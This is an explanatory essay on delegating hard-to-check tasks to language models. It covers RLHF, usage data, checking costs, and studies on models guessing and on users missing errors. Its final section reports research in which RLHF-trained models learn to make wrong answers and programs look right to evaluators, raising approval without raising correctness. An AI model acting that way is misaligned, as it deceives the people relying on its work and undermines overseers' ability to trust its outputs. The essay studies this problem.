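# Using instruction-following language models for tasks whose results are hard to check

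## What instruction-following models are asked to do, and what checking costs

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. An instruction-following model is a language model trained further to carry out written requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, and people use them to write code, reports, letters, plans and stories. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

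Whoever receives such an output still has to check whether it is correct, or at least good enough, and the effort this takes varies enormously. A hard-to-check task is one where checking takes the user nearly as much effort as doing the work, or needs a skill the user lacks. For example, someone who reads no Portuguese can have a model write a rental contract in Portuguese within a minute, but cannot tell whether the contract is sound. If they look over a faulty contract and judge it to be fine, the contract is an accepted error, meaning a wrong output that the person checking it takes to be right.

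OpenAI's researchers had the same difficulty in 2022, when they built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They had to decide whether its outputs were good, but most customer requests had no answer key.

### How a text predictor comes to follow instructions

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word across a broad sample of internet text. Predicting text is a different skill from doing what someone asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave both models a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, which is a reasonable guess at what comes next on a web page, since writing exercises often appear in lists.

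To train GPT-3 to follow instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labellers, after a screening test. The labellers first wrote good responses by hand to prompts (a prompt is the text a user submits). OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these responses.

Then came rankings. For each prompt in a larger set of about 33,000, a labeller saw between four and nine responses and put them in order. Nine responses contain 36 pairs, so one ranking yields a lot of comparisons. On these comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model: a second, smaller model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. For each pair, training pushes down the quantity

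−log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

where the two r's are the scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores then stands for the log odds that a labeller would prefer one response to the other. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, a gap of 3 means 95%. Truth enters this formula only as far as the labeller noticed it and cared.

The remaining step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model receives a customer's prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty increases as the model moves further from the version trained on demonstrations, because too much training on the score alone produces responses that the reward model mistakenly rates highly. No person rates the responses during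 this step, so human judgement affects it only through the reward model's predictions. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The main test was again labellers' preferences. They chose the largest InstructGPT over a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the quirks of the 40 people who produced it.

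Two labellers comparing the same pair of responses agreed about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If each pair had a right answer and labellers missed it independently and equally often, 73% agreement would mean that each labeller was right about 84% of the time. Most comparisons went to only one contractor because of cost, so there was usually no second opinion to catch a mistake. The labellers were also not the customers, and they saw each prompt without knowing what the response was for. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeller could read a request differently from how its sender meant it.

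According to a footnote in the paper, OpenAI generally told labellers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. This was sensible, since uninformed judgments are of little use, but it also meant that the requests hardest for labellers to check tended to drop out of the evidence.

In one of the paper's examples, the researchers gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT a short program that computes binomial coefficients and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT gave a fluent two-sentence explanation, but according to the caption it was not quite correct. A person who needed the explanation would have had trouble noticing the error.

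There were some tests with a more factual standard. On tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. On the other hand, the first version to come out of reinforcement learning did worse than GPT-3 on several public datasets with known answers, among them reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original next-word training back in repaired much of this damage, though not all of it. Preference had gone up while scores against an answer key went down, which is enough to show that they are different quantities. (A model that trains on approval might also learn to win approval without being right; how far this happens is a matter of dispute.)

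### What people ask for

The contractors also sorted the customers' requests by type. The paper gives these shares for the prompts in the ranking data:

| Type of request | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Generation (writing new text) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
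| Closed question answering (from a supplied text) | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

Generation and brainstorming make up about 57% of prompts. Typical examples, which the researchers modeled on real prompts, include requests for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach and for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career. Classification and question answering make up about 18%.

Ouyang and colleagues used these figures to explain why labellers preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 that the team had trained on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Labellers chose InstructGPT in 78% of comparisons with the FLAN version and 79% with the T0 version. The researchers gave two reasons. Public datasets consist mostly of tasks that a program can score automatically, such as classification and question answering, and those were a small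 part of what customers wanted. It is also hard to make public datasets as varied as what real users type. The comparison somewhat favours InstructGPT, which was trained on the same kind of prompt and on the preferences of the same kind of judge. The argument about coverage still holds, because a benchmark needs ground truth, an independent standard of correctness for scoring an output, and there is none for the story about the bear and the seal.

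These customers were an unusual sample. They were trying out models on OpenAI's Playground web page, for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, and over 96% of the data was in English. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) later studied use by the general public in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classifying about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They used another language model to label the messages so that no person had to read them, and compared its labels with human ones on a public set of conversations. By mid-2025, about 29% of messages were for practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness), about 24% for writing, about 24% for seeking information, and 4.2% for computer programming.

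In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to work on text they had supplied. Having written the original can make the result easier to check. Someone who wrote a clumsy email knows what they meant to say and can see whether the new version still says it. But these requests also include translations, where the user may be unable to read one of the two texts, and summaries, which the user may want so that they don't have to read the original. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of all messages, and someone still learning a subject is usually badly placed to judge the lesson.

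OpenAI has since extended the data to September 2026, and Rijo (2026) examines each file in the release in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Practical guidance is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and writing has fallen to 21.4%. In a little over two years, images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%, while technical help, which covers programming, mathematics and data analysis, fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. About a third of requests (32.2%) relate to work. These figures should not be combined with those in the 2025 paper, because OpenAI enlarged the monthly sample and restated the earlier months, so the two series do not match exactly (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*).

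People may still be asking for code outside the chat window. Chatterji and colleagues suggested that programming had moved to software that calls the models directly and to agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps and use tools, for example to read files and run programs. The data exclude business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the figures therefore probably underrepresent business and technical use.

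By contrast, coding was the top use on the Claude website in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site citing Anthropic's data. Coding there was also shifting towards Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The June *Economic Index* report (Anthropic, 2026) instead classified conversations in Anthropic's chat and office products by what they produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth. Over 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing were personal, while those that produced plans and strategies were split almost evenly between work and private life.

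According to the same report, when people write a blog post or article with Claude in a chat, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session for this work has one human prompt. The requests are similar. Users may not read carefully in every round of a chat, but each round is a chance to spot a problem, whereas a session with one prompt leaves all the checking to the end.

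### Four ways to check an output

One can check an output by running it, looking it up, having an expert judge it, or waiting to see what happens. These methods differ in how much they cost and which errors they miss.

People can check code, formulas and spreadsheets by running them, which is fast and can be repeated as often as they like. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), a blog post about how to tell whether a model's answer is correct, puts code among the tasks that take less work to check than to solve, along with mathematical proofs, which proof-checking software can verify. This is only partly right for code, because a program that runs without crashing may still compute the wrong thing, and tests cover only the cases that someone thought to test.

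People can check facts, quotations and references by looking them up. The post gives the example of a web address that the model supplies, which a reader can click to see whether the page exists. Checking whether the page supports the sentence that cites it takes longer, because somebody has to read the page.

Checking an answer sometimes takes as much work as producing it. The post gives the example of a model that has to copy one number out of a badly labelled table in each of a million PDF files. To check any single answer, a person has to open the file, find the table and read off the number. The post's next example is translation, which it says you can verify only by translating the text yourself. That doesn't seem right for fluent bilinguals, who can often see a mistake at a glance, or for everybody else, who can't check the translation at all.

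The post also includes an objection to the popular remedy of having a second model verify the first: if verifying is about as hard as solving, the verifier deserves no more trust than the solver. That depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If they err on different items, their disagreements are worth examining. Some items with ground truth make it possible to measure how often this helps, but the objection holds if there are none.

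The post leaves out creative work because the standard for it is subjective. That is reasonable for the post's purpose, but creative work is a large part of what people ask models to do.

Experts can judge reports, designs and analyses that nobody can check by running them or looking up an answer, and there is good evidence of how much time this takes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, each with a request and finished work by an experienced professional. The tasks take such a professional seven hours on average. To grade the models, OpenAI had experts from the same occupation compare unlabelled deliverables, some human and some from models, and a single comparison took over an hour. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, so even an hour of expert attention does not guarantee a verdict that another expert would share. This is close to the 73%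 agreement among InstructGPT's contractors, though the GDPval tasks were far more demanding. An automated grader that OpenAI trained on the experts' style of judgement agreed with them 66% of the time, at much lower cost.

When GPT-5, the OpenAI model in that test, lost, the experts' main complaint was formatting. Over half of the PDF files it generated had stray black squares in them. A prompt that told it to render its files and inspect them eliminated the squares. Anyone who opens the file can see a black square, but miscalculations and invented data, which all the models sometimes produced, are harder to spot because they don't make the page look any different.

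The quality of advice or a plan depends on what happens afterwards, so the only real way to check it is to wait. This is slow, and by the time a mistake shows, the user has already suffered the consequences. Even then, one outcome is rarely strong evidence, since a patient may recover despite bad advice. The InstructGPT team faced a related problem when judging outputs before anyone had used them. For a while, its labellers rated whether an output was potentially harmful, but the team dropped this rating because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

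Most real outputs need several of these checks. A user can easily recompute the arithmetic in a consultant's report and look up its sources, but that checks only part of the report. Someone who knows the industry has to judge the argument, and the recommendation proves right or wrong a year later.

### When delegating a task pays

Whether it makes sense to hand a task to a model depends on more than how good the model is. Suppose that doing the task oneself takes T minutes. Delegating it costs, on average,

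g + v + (1 − p)·d·T + (1 − p)·(1 − d)·L

minutes. Here g is the time to write the instructions and v the time to check the output. The chance of a good output is p, and d is the chance that checking catches a bad one, in which case the user does the task by hand after all. If checking misses it, the user later suffers a loss L, in minutes of work to put things right.

The following numbers are invented. Let T = 120, g = 5, v = 20, p = 0.8 and L = 3000, so that a missed error costs fifty hours. Compare a user who catches nine bad outputs in ten with one who catches three in ten:

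| Catch rate d | Instructing, checking and redoing | Expected loss from missed errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 46.6 | 60 | 106.6 |
| 0.3 | 32.2 | 420 | 452.2 |

Doing the work by hand takes 120 minutes. Delegating saves the careful checker a little time but loses the poor checker more than five hours per task, although both use the same model and instructions and spend twenty minutes checking. To break even, a checker has to catch about 88% of the errors. For the poor checker, the model would have to be right about 96% of the time before delegating saved time. The poor checker still looks about 14 minutes faster than the careful one on the day, because they find fewer errors to fix.

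When the stakes are low, it can be rational not to check. If a missed error wastes 60 minutes instead of 3000, even the poor checker spends only about 41 minutes in total, and someone who never checks spends 17. The formula leaves out the mistakes people make themselves and the good outputs they misjudge and throw away.

It also treats the catch rate as fixed, although more checking catches more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If a fault takes κ minutes to find on average, and the searcher has no better idea where to look as time goes on, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). With the invented numbers, the careful checker's catch rate of 0.9 after twenty minutes means a κ of about 9 minutes, and the poor checker's rate of 0.3 means about 56. The careful checker should then check for about 36 minutes, which brings the total down to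 74. The poor checker does best by checking for about 131 minutes, longer than the task itself takes, and the total is still 216. A task is hard to check when no amount of checking makes delegation worthwhile, as is the case for the poor checker, and this depends on the person as much as on the task.

Lijo derives from the same law that someone who knows the model's error rate and checks for the best length of time lets errors through at a rate of κ/(c − R), where c is the later cost of a missed error and R is the cost of fixing one that checking finds. This rate doesn't depend on the model's own error rate. When the model improves, the person therefore checks less and finishes sooner, but the finished work contains as many errors as before, until the model gets so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. For the same person to let fewer errors through, errors have to become easier to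 find or matter more. The exact result depends on the search law and on each draft having at most one error that matters, and Lijo shows that it fails under other plausible laws.

A more robust conclusion is that, whatever the search law, people who trust the model too much check no longer than they should and let through at least as many errors as they would if they checked for the right length of time. In Lijo's example, a fault takes 5 minutes to find and the user believes the model errs a tenth as often as it does. The user seems to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once later repairs are counted. A user who instead overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes.

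Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When its instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This is weak evidence about people. The closest human evidence Lijo discusses comes from consultants who used a model on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They finished faster than colleagues who worked without it and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Over-trust could explain this, but the consultants may also have checked little because an experiment had low stakes for them.

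Checking also limits how much time even a perfect model can save. With p = 1 in the invented example, instructing and checking still take 25 minutes, so the work can go at most 4.8 times as fast. OpenAI announced GDPval by saying that models could do its tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. When an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures, the paper's estimated speedup for GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit that speedup to 3.6 times. Better models can raise it to that limit, but any further gain requires shortening or skipping the review.

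A user can safely skip checking only if they know how often the model is wrong on this kind of task. In another of Lijo's examples, checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that threshold, a user would need 352 checked drafts in a row with no faults. The catch rate is even harder to learn, because people don't know about the errors they miss. To measure it, somebody has to plant errors or compare work that has already passed checking with ground truth.

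## Answers in place of refusals, and whether users notice errors

A model that cannot answer a question can decline it or answer anyway. Declining takes a few seconds of the user's time, but if the model gives a wrong answer that looks right, the user has to find the mistake or will end up accepting it. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) reports how often models gave wrong answers instead of declining, and how many of the errors people missed when they judged the answers.

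### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

The study covered three families of models: OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from an open scientific initiative. Within a family, the researchers could compare small models with large ones, and models trained only to predict text with instruction-following models. The models answered five types of question: additions, anagrams, geography questions whose answer is a town or city, science questions, and "transforms", which ask the model to reformat supplied information.

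All five types have known correct answers and come in easy and hard versions. To measure how hard a question was for people, the researchers started with a feature they could compute, such as the number of carried digits in an addition or letters in an anagram. They then used human participants' failure rates to convert these features to a common scale from 0 to 100. About 80% of people should fail a question rated 80.

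The researchers sorted the models' responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses included "I don't know" and replies that strayed from the question.

Larger and more instructable models gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and often gave plausible wrong answers to questions that an earlier model would have avoided. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, described the outcome as "more correct, but also more incorrect" in Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*. People tend to hold back on problems beyond their ability, but according to the Universitat Politècnica de València press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the models did not avoid hard questions more than easy ones. Users therefore could not assume that a model was able to handle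 a question just because it gave an answer.

Part of the fall in avoidance is less worrying than it sounds because it comes from models giving fewer off-topic replies. A plain text predictor often produces something other than an answer, as GPT-3 did when it responded to a request for a story with more writing assignments. Training a model to follow instructions gets rid of such replies, including on questions the model can't answer correctly. On those questions, the user loses a clear sign of failure, since an off-topic reply is obviously useless but a wrong answer in the right format may go unnoticed.

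### No safe level of difficulty

People could cope with a fallible model if they knew where it fails. Suppose that at a given difficulty the model gives a wrong answer with probability w, and a person who sees a wrong answer accepts it with probability a. The share of questions that end in an accepted error is w × a, so that difficulty is safe if either number is close to zero. Ideally, w would be near zero for easy questions and a would be near zero for hard ones, where people have reason to be suspicious.

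Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which the models reliably avoided mistakes or people reliably noticed them. The models made fewer mistakes on easy questions, but still made some on even the easiest. Newer models had improved mainly on hard questions, so they were no closer to answering all the easy ones correctly. The human judges could tell which questions were hard, but they still often marked wrong answers to them as correct, even though they could choose "I'm not sure". The judges misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time, according to the technology news site Futurism.

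"Safe" is a strict standard here. Somebody who wants help with a crossword can tolerate accepting a few wrong answers and may reasonably not check at all. The finding matters more to people who check only the hard parts of a model's work. They would have missed the errors on easy questions and, despite checking, some of the errors on hard ones.

Experts pointed out several limits of the paper in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Josep Curto noted that the human judges were not specialists, so people who work in a field might catch more errors. Andreas Kaltenbrunner doubted that many users ask language models for anagrams or additions. His point about how typical the tasks are is fair, but a study like this needs questions with known answers and adjustable difficulty, which rules out tasks such as writing a business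 plan.

The models were also old by the time the paper came out. Pablo Haya pointed out that *Nature* had received it in June 2023. He tried some of its example prompts on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. The researchers published a collection of failures by o1-preview and three other models that were recent at the time. In one of them, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models worked for between 50 and more than 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Zhou and colleagues established a trend up to GPT-4, but neither their later examples nor Haya's give an error rate for the newer models, because both sets were picked by hand.

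### Why guessing pays

Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain such answers in two steps.

The first step concerns training on text, where a model can learn a birthday only by seeing it often enough, because birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. A finished product could still avoid these wrong answers by replying "I don't know". The second step is meant to explain why models so often give an answer instead.

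Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right. The expected score from guessing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and the expected score from declining is 0. Guessing therefore pays whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365. A developer who selects models by such scores will favour the ones that guess.

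Kalai and colleagues propose to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the instructions state openly. The expected score from answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, shows that this is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t. So a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

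With t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper mistakenly prints 2.) If a model is 60% confident, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Some school exams have long used such penalties, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include SWE-bench, which scores whether a model's change to a program passes a set of tests. The exception, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a passable answer that contains invented facts. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They expect little from adding another specialised test for made-up facts, because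 developers would still compete on the existing benchmarks.

The algebra is correct, but it only describes what a test-taker who wants points should do. Evidence from real models is needed to determine how much of their guessing comes from developers trying to raise these scores. The proposal also works only for questions with an answer key, which excludes most of the writing, advice and planning that people ask for.

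The threshold t is also hard to choose, since it should depend on how much a wrong answer harms the person asking. A wrong date in a pub quiz does little more harm than a blank, but a wrong dose of medicine does much more. Kalai and colleagues concede that matching the penalty to real harm is impractical for a general benchmark. They argue that a somewhat arbitrary threshold is fine as long as the model is told what it is.

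### Whether later models decline more

OpenAI has shown how much the scoring rule matters with two of its own models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the research, gives their results on SimpleQA, a test made up of difficult short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. By accuracy alone the older model wins, with nearly three times as many wrong answers. Applying the penalties to these percentages gives the following points per 100 questions:

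| Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Declining every question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (t = 0) | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | −201 | −56 | 0 |

The table applies these penalties to answers that both models gave without them. Still, someone for whom a wrong fact does as much harm as a right one does good would have been better off using neither model for these questions.

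Some tests now penalize errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis built one in 2025. Its October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has questions from business, law, health, software and other fields. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to t = 0.5. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, with 79% right and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered, so more than half of the questions it doesn't get right receive a wrong answer.

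By contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, and mostly declines the rest. Its wrong answers therefore can't exceed 4% of all questions. A low rate doesn't show that a model is useful, though, since a model that declined everything would score 0%. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Artificial Analysis also kept the questions hard by removing those that had become too easy, so none of these rates carry over to everyday use.

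*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes the same split. Two of the three leading models in its comparison nearly always guessed when they could not answer a factual question correctly, while all six Jais 3 models mostly declined. The trend that Zhou and colleagues found therefore no longer holds for models in general, and many users will not know whether their model tends to guess or decline.

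It also matters whether a model declines the right questions. Kalai and colleagues later tested four leading models with the threshold stated in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that declined every question.

Moon ran a similar test on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 short questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined fewer questions at the higher threshold, although they should have declined more. They barely responded to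 the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right. The option to abstain therefore affected these models much more than the threshold did. Larger models respond to thresholds better, but a high rate of declining is weak evidence that a model can identify the questions it would get wrong.

### How often users question an answer

When a model guesses, the user has to notice. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied what people write after receiving an answer, using two collections of real conversations from 2023 to 2025. One contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people had shared publicly. The other comes from ChatGPT users who had agreed to have their conversations recorded.

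Biswas and Lin found 368,644 cases in which a model had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message responded to it. A language model classified each reply as checking (the user asks for a source or asks "Are you sure?"), challenging (the user says the answer is wrong or proposes a different one) or accepting (the user carries on). Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the replies and carried on without visibly questioning it in the rest.

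Users often had little to check answers with. Answers appealed to an outside authority, such as research, experts or an official report, in 31.9% of cases, but only 1.33% contained a web address, and those that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to contain one. Sometimes the authority doesn't exist. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* cited court decisions that they later learned were invented.

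The true gap between these two figures is probably somewhat smaller. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to authority by matching phrases, and when one person reviewed about 20 of the matches, only 67% were actual appeals to authority. With that correction, appeals to authority still outnumber web addresses by about 16 to 1. Some of the records also lacked the source panels that users saw on screen.

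Users questioned answers more in some kinds of conversation than in others. Among conversations with at least five of these exchanges, Biswas and Lin singled out the tenth with the most questioning, in which users questioned roughly 70% of the answers or more. This group included 14.0% of the technical help conversations and 12.4% of those that sought information, but only 5.2% of the writing conversations. One likely reason is that users can often see technical advice fail, as when a suggested command returns an error message, while problems in a rewritten paragraph are harder to spot. Users also questioned answers with hedged wording slightly more, but experiments that vary how answers are presented would better show whether the hedging is the cause.

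The 71.3% of answers counted as accepted includes claims that users looked up elsewhere and found correct, so it is not the share that went unchecked. The data exclude people who left the conversation after the answer. The 28.7% includes people who wrongly disputed a correct answer and people who asked the model whether it was sure and believed the reply. Biswas and Lin did not measure which answers were right, so their data can't show what share of the errors users caught. The data do show that most answers get no visible objection, so a developer who waits for complaints will hear about only some of the mistakes.

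Seeing the checks that users make outside the chat requires watching them work. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, had 16 academic researchers think aloud for half an hour while they used a model for a task they had already planned. The participants were practised at assessing sources but still had trouble, because the tools often didn't show where a claim came from, or misreported the source they cited. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than they referred to in the text, so the reader has to work out which source supports which claim. None of the participants who worked with Gemini used its built-in double-check function.

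### Finished work and confident explanations

People seem to question an output less when it looks more finished. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) compared conversations that produced a document, program or similar item with those that didn't, using 9,830 conversations on the Claude website from one week in January 2026. Users who were having something made were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning, and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

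A polished look may lead people to trust the work too readily. Anthropic offers two other, less troubling explanations. Factual precision may matter less for some of these items, such as the design of a screen, and users may check the work outside the chat, by testing a program or showing a draft to a colleague. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Checking outside the chat is quite plausible for code, which users can run. It is less plausible for a long report, because the easiest check would be to ask about a doubtful passage in the same conversation.

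A study of engineering students removes one of these uncertainties, because the researchers knew which answers were wrong. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, had 24 undergraduates compare answers from versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude to ten questions about digital circuits. All the students were taking or had recently taken a course on the subject. On the first seven questions, none of the models' answers matched the official solution, but in 68% of their judgments on those questions, the students marked a wrong answer as correct.

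For each question, a student compared the answers of two models and marked the first, the second, both, or neither as correct. Both models were wrong on these seven questions, so a student choosing at random would have marked a wrong answer as correct 75% of the time, and the students did barely better than that.

The study is small, and its design may have made the students look worse than they are. They knew which companies' models they were comparing, they had nothing to gain from being right, and being asked which model was correct suggested that one of them was. The grading also gave no credit for nearly correct answers. Thota and colleagues attribute the result to the models' confident, well-organised explanations, but they didn't vary the explanations, so this is a guess. A simpler possible reason is that to check a model's description of a counting circuit, a student has to work through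 the circuit's states one clock tick at a time, and by then they have solved the problem themselves.

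## Training on human approval, and the dispute over whether it teaches models to mislead

The engineering students accepted most of the wrong answers they judged. Developers also use people's judgements to train instruction-following models, so if raters reward errors that come with a good explanation, a model could learn to produce more of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this happened in their experiments. Another team later examined the code and argued that faults in the set-up had produced much of the effect.

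### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways to score an output. True correctness is whether the answer is right or the program works. Checking this often takes several experts with no time limit, which costs too much for routine training. Human approval is whether one person with limited time judges the output to be right. The training reward is an automatic score that approximates human approval and takes little enough computation to use on every response. In RLHF it usually comes from a reward model.

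Training raises only the training reward directly. The developer hopes that approval and correctness will rise with it, but approval can rise alone. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, h the chance that a person approves a correct output, and a the chance that they accept a wrong one. Then

approval = p·h + (1 − p)·a

In an invented example, half of a model's outputs are correct (p = 0.5), and people approve 70% of the correct outputs (h = 0.7) and 40% of the wrong ones (a = 0.4), so they approve 55% of all outputs. If training raises a to 0.6 and changes nothing else, they approve 65%. The model is wrong as often as before, but people catch fewer of its errors.

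A model has to solve more problems to raise p, which may be beyond its ability, but it can raise a just by presenting its answers better. The reward is the same wherever the raters whose judgments it is based on couldn't tell the difference.

Flawed output that earns a high training reward often doesn't fool people. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that learned to score well on an automatic measure with barely readable summaries, a problem a developer would notice after looking at a few. They wanted to know whether RLHF also produces errors that people miss, without anyone intending it to. In earlier experiments, researchers had provoked misleading behaviour on purpose, through the prompt, the training data or a reward designed to be easy to exploit.

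### The experiment

The team chose two tasks with ground truth. The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model chooses between the correct answer and the wrong answer that got the most human votes, then argues for its choice. The programming task uses APPS, a set of difficult coding problems with 34 tests each on average. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of its problem's tests.

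The two models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, were small, with 7 billion parameters each. The team gave them some training on good examples, then reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. For reading, the team tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' responses to their prompt.

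There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests. This crude rule correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely than the programs' true correctness did (0.49).

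For the human study, the team hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. They judged the model's outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced each output. They had 3 minutes for a reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. The team paid them more for correct verdicts.

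Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three settings and the evaluators made more mistakes:

| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Accepted errors, before and after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
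| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

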